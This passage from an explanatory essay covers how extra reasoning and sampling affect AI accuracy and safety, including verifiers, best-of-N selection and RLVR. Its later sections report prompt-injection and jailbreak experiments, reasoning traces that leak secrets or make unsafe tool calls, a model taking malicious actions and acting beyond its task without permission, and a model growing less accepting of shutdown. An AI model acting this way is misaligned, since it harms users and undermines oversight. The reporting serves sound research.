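They also report that the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule. The second figure looks too high. The models reached a correct answer at some point on 76.6% of questions and finished with one on 64.3%, so they can have abandoned a correct answer on at most 12.3% of questions, if the rule ran on the same chains. The accuracy figures still show that the rule did not help. It saved some correct answers from later revision, but it also cut off chains that had settled on a wrong answer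 and would have corrected it.

Training a model to decide when to reason did a little better. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between answering directly and reasoning first, used about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reflection. Their accuracy was almost the same (66.3% and 66.6%), but DualMind-VLM lost a correct answer on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. The models differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole difference.

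The large gains in Caldarella and colleagues' first table come from stopping at the first correct answer, which requires the answer key. Without the key, a stopping rule has to estimate whether the current answer is right, and an answer that stays the same for several steps may still be wrong.

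## Does drawing many answers and picking one remove the errors that remain?

Drawing many answers and picking one corrects an error only if the model produces a right answer at least once and the system then chooses it. Like a stopping rule, that choice depends on judging whether an answer is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the two requirements separately, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. In the paper, *coverage* is the share of problems with at least one right answer among k samples, also written pass@k.

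### How often a right answer appears

If each sample has a probability p of being right, all k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, a hundred samples contain a right answer about 63% of the time, and five hundred about 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that samples are independent once the question is fixed, and samples from one model come close to this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Once each model's average error on a question was subtracted, the errors of two samples were almost uncorrelated. The samples still share that average error, which corresponds to a low p in the formula.

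Problems differ in difficulty, so coverage of a whole test rises more gradually than the formula gives for one problem. Suppose a quarter of the problems have a p of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%:

| Samples per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

After the first step, each tenfold increase adds about 24 points. Brown and colleagues found similar curves for many models and tasks, with coverage rising almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

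Coverage did not always rise with more samples. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Enough samples would in theory include a correct program, but that may take far more than anyone could practically draw.

### A right answer that nobody picks

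Tests can automatically pick out a working bug fix, but the MATH collection of mathematics problems has no such checker. For these problems, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one scored highest by a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers), and taking a vote weighted by those scores.

Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from any of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, a right answer was among the 10,000 samples but the system returned a wrong one.

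A vote picks the most common answer, so it can't find a right answer that appears once in a thousand samples. A reward model could in principle, if the reasoning behind that answer looked better than the rest. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought that had led to right answers on school arithmetic problems. Over 90% were sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. So even the rare right answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and a better reward model might have recognized more of them.

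### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose 1% of a model's samples are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 17% of the time. Out of 100,000 samples, it accepts 1,000 right answers and 4,950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is still right about 17% of the time.

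*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability e, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

The number of samples does not appear in it. A better model or verifier lowers this share, but more sampling does not. In the example, 90% of accepted answers would be right only if the verifier accepted no more than about 0.11% of wrong answers.

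Checking each answer again would help if the verifier's mistakes were independent. Two independent checks would raise the 17% to 80%, and three to 99%. But a fixed set of tests gives a faulty program the same result each time, and a language model used as a judge may repeat its mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore accounts for how strongly repeated checks agree in its proposed method for dividing computation between sampling and checking.

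*NOVA* (2026) models a verifier whose false acceptance rate falls as a power of the computation used on each answer. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.11% takes about 45 times as much computation if the rate is inversely proportional to computation, and about 2,000 times as much if it is inversely proportional to the square root of computation.

Drawing more samples does the most harm on problems the model never solves. With the same verifier, one attempt at such a problem produces an accepted wrong answer 5% of the time, 14 attempts produce at least one about half the time, and 100 attempts produce at least one more than 99% of the time. A system that would have reported no answer after a few attempts therefore almost always returns a wrong answer after 100.

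### Testing programs with incomplete tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this problem on two sets of short programming tasks. Each set has its original tests and a much larger group of tests that other researchers added later. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger group to check which accepted programs were correct.

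One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For several of them, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o. These models can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by sampling until a program passes, however many samples they draw. The result applies to this verifier, and most of the gap came from tasks with poor tests.

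Stroebl and colleagues also looked at the best number of attempts when false successes are penalized. They scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0 and an accepted but faulty program as a negative number. When a faulty program scored −4, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. For some models, false successes built up slowly and the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty was small. They could not explain this difference between models.

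More attempts help only up to a point because models solve easy problems early. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half of the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. After one attempt, 87% of the accepted answers are right, because nearly all of them are for easy problems. With unlimited attempts, the system returns an answer to every problem, but only 56% of the answers are right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is four attempts per problem.

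Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions through the tests for 122 programming problems, and some failed on 35 of the problems. These false rejections matter less because the system can keep sampling until a correct program passes.

Proofs written in ordinary language have no test suite, so another language model often has to check them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a method in which a model splits a solution into pieces, proposes errors in them and votes on whether each error is real. Training cut the computation needed to reject 58% of wrong solutions by almost a factor of four. A verifier with that rejection rate still accepts 42% of wrong solutions. Even if half of all solutions were right and the verifier accepted every right one, only about 70% of the solutions it accepted would be right.

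### Choosing the highest score

*Best-of-N* sampling draws N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The reward model only has to rank the answers, not accept or reject them, but its scoring mistakes still affect which one is returned. If it gives a wrong answer a very high score, a larger sample is more likely to include that answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They chose answers with a small reward model and scored them with the large one. As the number of answers drawn (N) grew, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, which they call *overoptimization*.

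For best-of-N, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

The score peaks when d equals α/2β and returns to its starting level when d is twice that. Because d grows slowly with N, the decline is slow too. If the best number of samples were 20, it would take about 9,700 samples to lose the whole gain. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, gave better true scores.

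Random noise in the scores does not explain the fall by itself. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. The chosen answer would be worse than its score suggests, like the overrated chess moves that Sheppard described, but average quality would never fall as the score rose. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else also goes wrong.

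More training data helps a reward model, but with strongly diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the paper's experiments fit this limit closely. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit by about 41%.

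Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse once N is too large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound how far the chosen answer falls short of a very good one by

C/N + ε√N

where ε is the typical error of the reward model, and C is larger when the language model rarely produces very good answers. Drawing more samples makes C/N smaller and ε√N larger. With the best N, a reward model with an eighth of the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

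Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, ignores answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. One very high score therefore can't decide the outcome alone. The method's quality is guaranteed not to fall below a certain level as N grows, and its bound shrinks in proportion to ε. They also prove that no method of choosing can do better in the worst case, however many samples it draws.

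They tested both methods on school arithmetic with a small Microsoft model. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy, compared with drawing a single answer, when it could draw up to 8,192 samples.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
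| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The difference between the methods is clearly larger than the margin of error only with OASST. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of method. InferenceTimePessimism had an advantage here because the researchers picked its best setting after seeing the results.

### Does training widen coverage or use it up?

Many reasoning models learn through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. This could let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it could only reduce the number of samples it needs to solve problems it already could.

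*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few samples, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved.

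Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that the model stopped finding some rarer ones. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions, however, widened the range of problems it could solve.

Replies have questioned both the measure Yue and colleagues used and their conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that a sample should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and finds that RLVR promotes correct reasoning by that measure. Yue and colleagues had anticipated that some correct answers might be lucky guesses, so they read a few dozen solutions to the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one sound solution for most of those problems. Luck is also unlikely to explain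 their programming results, because a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making known steps more reliable can create new abilities. A solution of 20 steps, each with a 60% chance of being right, succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. A problem that 256 samples would almost never have solved now takes a handful of samples, even though none of the steps is new.

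Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the loss of coverage on training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a solution, so more training on that problem can't improve coverage but can make the model's answers less varied. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised accuracy with one sample from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

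Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised coverage on difficult tests above that of the original model. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times also became solvable during ordinary training, but this is weaker evidence because a few problems will seem to become solvable by chance. A problem with a 0.1% chance of being solved on each attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time.

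Later work leaves the question open. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method designed to preserve a model's ability to solve problems it gets right only occasionally. It reports that most of the method's advantage comes from preserving this ability, and that solving new problems still requires something else, such as a stronger teacher or tools. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR training changed which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

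Whether RLVR widens coverage seems to depend on which problems the model trains on and for how long. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters with the training methods of early 2025, so their results don't establish a limit on what the much larger training runs since then can achieve. Still, the model that does best with a single answer may not be the best choice for someone who plans to draw hundreds of samples.

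### Committees of different models

Another model might avoid a mistake that one model keeps making, but different models often share their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

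These shared mistakes also distort grading. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of most weaker models, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct. It lowered the scores of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* expresses the loss as a number of independent opinions. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging

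n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones. An unlimited number would be worth only 1.69. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did find more agreement within a company. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

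Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a similar limit for majority votes on yes-or-no questions. In their model, committee members partly share their tendencies to err. If each member is wrong 20% of the time and these tendencies have a correlation of 0.5, the majority's error rate falls only to about 12% as the committee grows without limit, whereas with independent errors it would fall to zero. In a test on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, a version of the theory that allowed for shared errors predicted the committees' losses much better than one that assumed independence.

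A varied group of models can still have high coverage. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. The rest would be useful only to someone who could tell which model to believe on each question.

### When a wrong answer cannot pass

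Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. In the example with 1% right answers, such a checker would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 100%, leaving only coverage to improve. If one attempt in a million succeeded, three million attempts would produce a proof about 95% of the time, and nobody would have to read the failed ones.

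An exact verifier reduces the harm from a shared error but doesn't eliminate it. If a thousand attempts all rely on the same false step, the verifier rejects them all, and the system ends up with no answer rather than a wrong one that looks well supported.

In 2026, AI systems solved open problems of this kind. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with complete proofs in Lean. In August, an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten problems after at least a decade without progress on their main questions. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI published Lean versions of the results and spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

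One of the ten results concerns how fast two players' chance of winning every round of a game shrinks when they play many rounds at once with the help of quantum physics. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on this subject as a graduate student.

The closest vector problem asks which point of a regular grid in many dimensions is nearest to a given point. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists another result, a proof that it is hard to find even a rough answer, whose distance may exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the number of dimensions. The problem is related to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

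These successes don't show how much came from drawing many attempts and how much from a stronger model. But they weaken the claim that errors in long arguments must persist because a model can't reliably judge its own work, since a model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct proof if something else rejects its failed attempts.

Even with an exact verifier, a system may fail to produce a right answer. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi, said the company also tried other major problems without success. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the ten results.

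Lean also checks only whether each step follows from the earlier ones, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. The model still has to choose useful steps, and if its attempts consistently leave out the right idea, more attempts may never include it.

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal problems into a form that a program can check. This works only as well as the translation, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not against what the person asking meant. For much of mathematics, experts can agree on the formal statement once and then rely on the checker. A request for medical advice or a business plan has no such statement, so the system must choose among its answers using a vote, a reward model or another fallible method.

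## Does more thinking make AI systems safer?

A language model that behaves well in ordinary use may misbehave when someone tries to make it do so. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page, hoping that a model reading it will follow them instead of the user's. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a forbidden request so that the model grants it. Longer reasoning gives the model more time to notice such an attack, but it also produces more text that the attack can influence.

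### Attacks that fail more often

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much reasoning they requested. They did not train the models against the attacks or describe the attacks to them.

In the simplest test, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then posed an arithmetic problem. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. One attack filled that text with example problems that were all given the attacker's answer. Adding examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. In one chain of reasoning, the model noticed the pattern and considered following it,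 then checked that the examples all lay between the tags and worked out the real answer.

Some attacks required the model to do something harder, such as give the correct answer multiplied by seven. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't carry out that instruction, so the attack failed. As the reasoning budget grew, the attack's success rate first rose and then fell, so a test over a narrow range of budgets could have shown only the rise or only the fall.

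Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough. Attackers who could use the model's internal weights to alter its input did better, and they still succeeded often if they could alter enough of the input. More reasoning helped the model in nearly every test, even against these attackers.

More reasoning had mixed effects on how well the models resisted harmful requests. Against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, they improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another language model rewrote the requests and learned from each refusal, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often turned a harmful request into a general question whose answer could serve good or bad purposes. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the automated grader, which counted answers as harmful even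 when the model's own rules may have allowed them.

An AI model can be compared to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably with more time but can't use it to fill gaps in the law. A model needs written rules, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to tell instructions from data. Extra reasoning helps it apply the rules to unfamiliar cases, but does not supply any of these.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried every prompt at the other four levels.

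| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Finding an attack took roughly twice as much work at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a person who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time at the highest level, compared with 99% at the lowest. The bottom row makes the higher levels look slightly better than they are, because the prompts tried at level 5 all came from weaker settings, and those tried at level 1 came from stronger ones.

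Attackers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. A monitor could watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Requesting more reasoning helped on average, but reasoning that ran far past the usual length had often got stuck in a loop.

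### When harm happens during the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting off reasoning that ran over and adding "Wait" when a model was about to stop early.

As the reasoning budget grew, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions more often, rising from about 35% to 75% of the time, and its rate of protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts stated the rule explicitly, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to apply it. At 100 tokens a model has barely begun to reason, so part of the gain comes from reasoning at all rather than only from reasoning longer. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at around 70%.

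Those figures count only the final answer. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, but open models show it. When Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning, the trend reversed. A 14-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000.

Small risks add up over a long chain of reasoning, as small chances of success do in repeated sampling. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The chance per token won't really be constant, but if the chain is visible, more reasoning can't undo an earlier leak.

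The risk from what appears in a model's reasoning depends on the attack. A planted instruction does no damage there if the model then ignores it, but a secret has leaked once it appears, even if the model mentions it only while deciding to withhold it.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside software from within their reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. One of Microsoft's Phi-4 models avoided the unsafe calls every time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. These models had no real tools, so the test is only a rough guide to how agents with real tools would behave. A model can correct a draft answer later in its reasoning, but it can't always undo an action such as sending an email.

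### Do superhuman chess programs have blind spots too?

The Go program KataGo keeps losing to the cyclic attack even with enormous amounts of search, which raises the question of whether other superhuman programs have similar weaknesses. Nobody can reliably tell when such a program's score for a difficult position is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) got around this by comparing a program's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value.

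Rotating a chess board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Swapping the colours and mirroring the board also keeps the value the same for the player to move. If a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after it. When a program scores two such positions very differently, at least one score is wrong, and a novice can see this without knowing which one.

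Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero on hundreds of thousands of positions, normally letting it search 400 positions for each score. It was usually consistent, but in extreme cases rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move had allowed a forced mate. Stockfish was also consistent on average but had some large failures.

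Eight times as much search cut Leela's failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the discrepancy. The relation was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of search removed roughly 30% to 47% of the remaining failures. If that trend continued, removing 99% of the failures would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

The researchers then deliberately looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Quadrupling its search from 400 positions to 1,600 nearly halved the share of random pawnless positions with a discrepancy above 0.5, from 0.09% to 0.05%. In three runs of the genetic algorithm against the 1,600-position version, the share was between 0.2% and 0.5%, four to ten times as high as for random positions.

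A chess program can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. These checks compare its scores for equivalent positions, such as a board and its mirror image, so they find only errors that differ between the two. If the program misjudges a fortress by the same amount on both boards, the scores agree and the check misses the error. Search also has the most trouble with these shared errors.

Reasoning designed to satisfy one check may not help with another. Fluri and colleagues compared GPT-4's probability that an event would happen with its probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to one, but in 10.9% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. Telling the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and this increase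 is small enough to be noise, but the improvement on the first check clearly didn't carry over to the second.

### Is Go a special case?

There is a good argument that the Go results are too pessimistic when applied to language models. KataGo's search uses the same network to score positions and choose which moves to try, and in a cyclic attack the rules of Go expose the mistake only many moves later. A language model with a clear written rule can check that rule at any point in its reasoning. That makes prompt injection more like KataGo's gift attack, where the rules expose the error after two or three moves and extra search removes it fairly easily.

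Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not respond between games, whereas a company that runs a language model on its own servers can limit repeated attempts, watch for attacks and update the model. Anyone who publishes a model's weights gives up most of these advantages. Leela's inconsistencies shrink quite quickly with search, so not every error in a superhuman game program declines very slowly.

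Longer reasoning has practical advantages as a defence. It usually improves ordinary performance, whereas the most thorough defensive training made KataGo weaker at normal Go. It also doesn't require anyone to predict the attack, and a user can request more of it when the stakes are high.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning should be a better defence when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, and therefore when the model is already fairly robust. The paper's experiments support this, and it recommends some training on attacked data before relying on extra reasoning. KataGo's defences did not clearly make extra search more useful, but this is compatible with the paper's results because the retrained adversaries had found rings unlike those in KataGo's training.

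The main weakness of the optimistic case is that the language-model tests resemble the first half of the Go experiments, when KataGo's defences looked successful against existing adversaries. Researchers then trained new adversaries that beat those defences. Wu and colleagues used simple attacks not adapted to long reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues included attacks that adapted to the model, which makes their results stronger, but they acknowledge that better attacks may exist. Their evidence shows that reasoning is a real defence when the rule is clear, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do after training against a model at its highest reasoning level.

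### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An AI system can also cause harm without an attacker. It may pursue the wrong goal again and again, or it may behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent by asking each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

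If a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, variance makes up 60% of its squared error and bias makes up the other 40%. If it is right 20% of the time, variance makes up only 20%, and if it is never right, all of the error is bias.

Averaging several answers reduces only the variance. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, where averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. In the example with 60% variance, averaging 32 answers would reduce the error to about 42% of its original size, and averaging more would never reduce it below 40%. A system that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it would have to reset the world before each new one.

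Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared responses to the same question. On science questions and programming tasks, errors were less consistent in the longer half of the responses, although both halves had similar average accuracy.

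The length of the reasoning may still not be the cause. When the researchers instead assigned larger reasoning budgets, errors became slightly *more* consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, and accuracy improved. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar contrast when they attacked models. Requesting more reasoning helped the models resist, but unusually long chains of reasoning did worse. The most likely explanation for both findings is that models tend to write more when their reasoning goes wrong.

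Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures on difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Results from Qwen3 models support this only in part. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed about the same or fell.

Their measure is a share of the error, so it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer. A model may also give the same wrong answer repeatedly on a science test because it lacks a fact, so consistent errors don't imply that it has a goal. Inconsistent answers can still shift on average. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample to one question about being disconnected, but another study found that it became less accepting of being switched off as it reasoned for longer.

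### Clear rules and unclear ones

Models can learn to use their reasoning to follow rules. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Wu and colleagues list it among the defences against harmful requests and prompt injection. In their own results, open models followed a stated rule more often when they could reason longer about how to apply it, which shows why the method could work.

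The method can't settle a case that the rules leave open. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model handles ambiguous instructions better than earlier ones and waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggest otherwise. In simulated environments, Astra took malicious actions, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software, in up to 12% of runs when it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access.

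Astra also often acted outside its task without a user's permission, after receiving only automated messages. In 27% of these cases, it stated that the messages were automated and went ahead anyway. More reasoning about whether a person had agreed would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already worked out the relevant fact. Similarly, models can detect that a question is unanswerable and still give a definite answer.

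### Judging safety research

AI companies hope to use AI systems for safety research, which requires the systems to judge ideas that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability with 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers had scored the proposals, and the model being tested had to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

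Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 48% at low effort. When it scored each proposal separately, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both settings.

The gain is encouraging but uncertain. It amounts to about 11 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and Fable 5 stood out as the best of several models. The two settings also used the same pairs, so their results aren't fully independent.

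More reasoning did not remove one bias. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and models focused on how well it did so even though the instructions told them not to. This hurt accuracy most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, about as much as the highest level of reasoning raised accuracy overall.

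Extra deliberation did not reliably help people either. The researchers first scored proposals alone and then discussed them in pairs. Their preferences agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Agreement rose only for judgments in which they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues built the test from those judgments.

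The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, since the models had no discussion partner and the people had only about six minutes to score each proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* questioned whether either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Baig and colleagues found that almost every other model scored close to chance, even at its maximum reasoning effort. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best models at general agent tasks.

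AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure their progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, each with a public test. The best methods reduced these failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used and to larger models. An agent can try many ideas and keep those that raise a score. For the proposals in TASTE, an agent has only its own judgment to guide it, and searching through more ideas would repeat any bias in that judgment.

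### What this means for testing and oversight

A test with little computation can miss what a system is able to do. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar games, tested GPT-6 Astra twice. The Next Web reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. According to R&D World, the scores differed because OpenAI's software carried over the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. A single attempt can also understate an ability, since a model that fails once may succeed within a few hundred tries. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore allow at least as much reasoning, as many attempts and as good software as a capable user could provide.

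An AI system can pass a safety test with a large search or reasoning budget and still have failures that the test missed. KataGo looked superhuman at every budget until someone trained an adversary against it, and Leela's worst inconsistencies rarely turned up until a program searched for them. A safety test therefore needs a search for failures as well as a large sample of ordinary cases. It should also be run at several budgets, because some failures, such as the unsafe calls in Wu and colleagues' test, appear only with long reasoning.

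The attacker has the easier task. KataGo had to judge every position correctly, but the program that beat it could win with far less search because it needed only one kind of position that KataGo misjudged. More reasoning can make such weaknesses rarer and harder to find, but once an attacker finds one that works reliably, anyone can reuse it with little effort.

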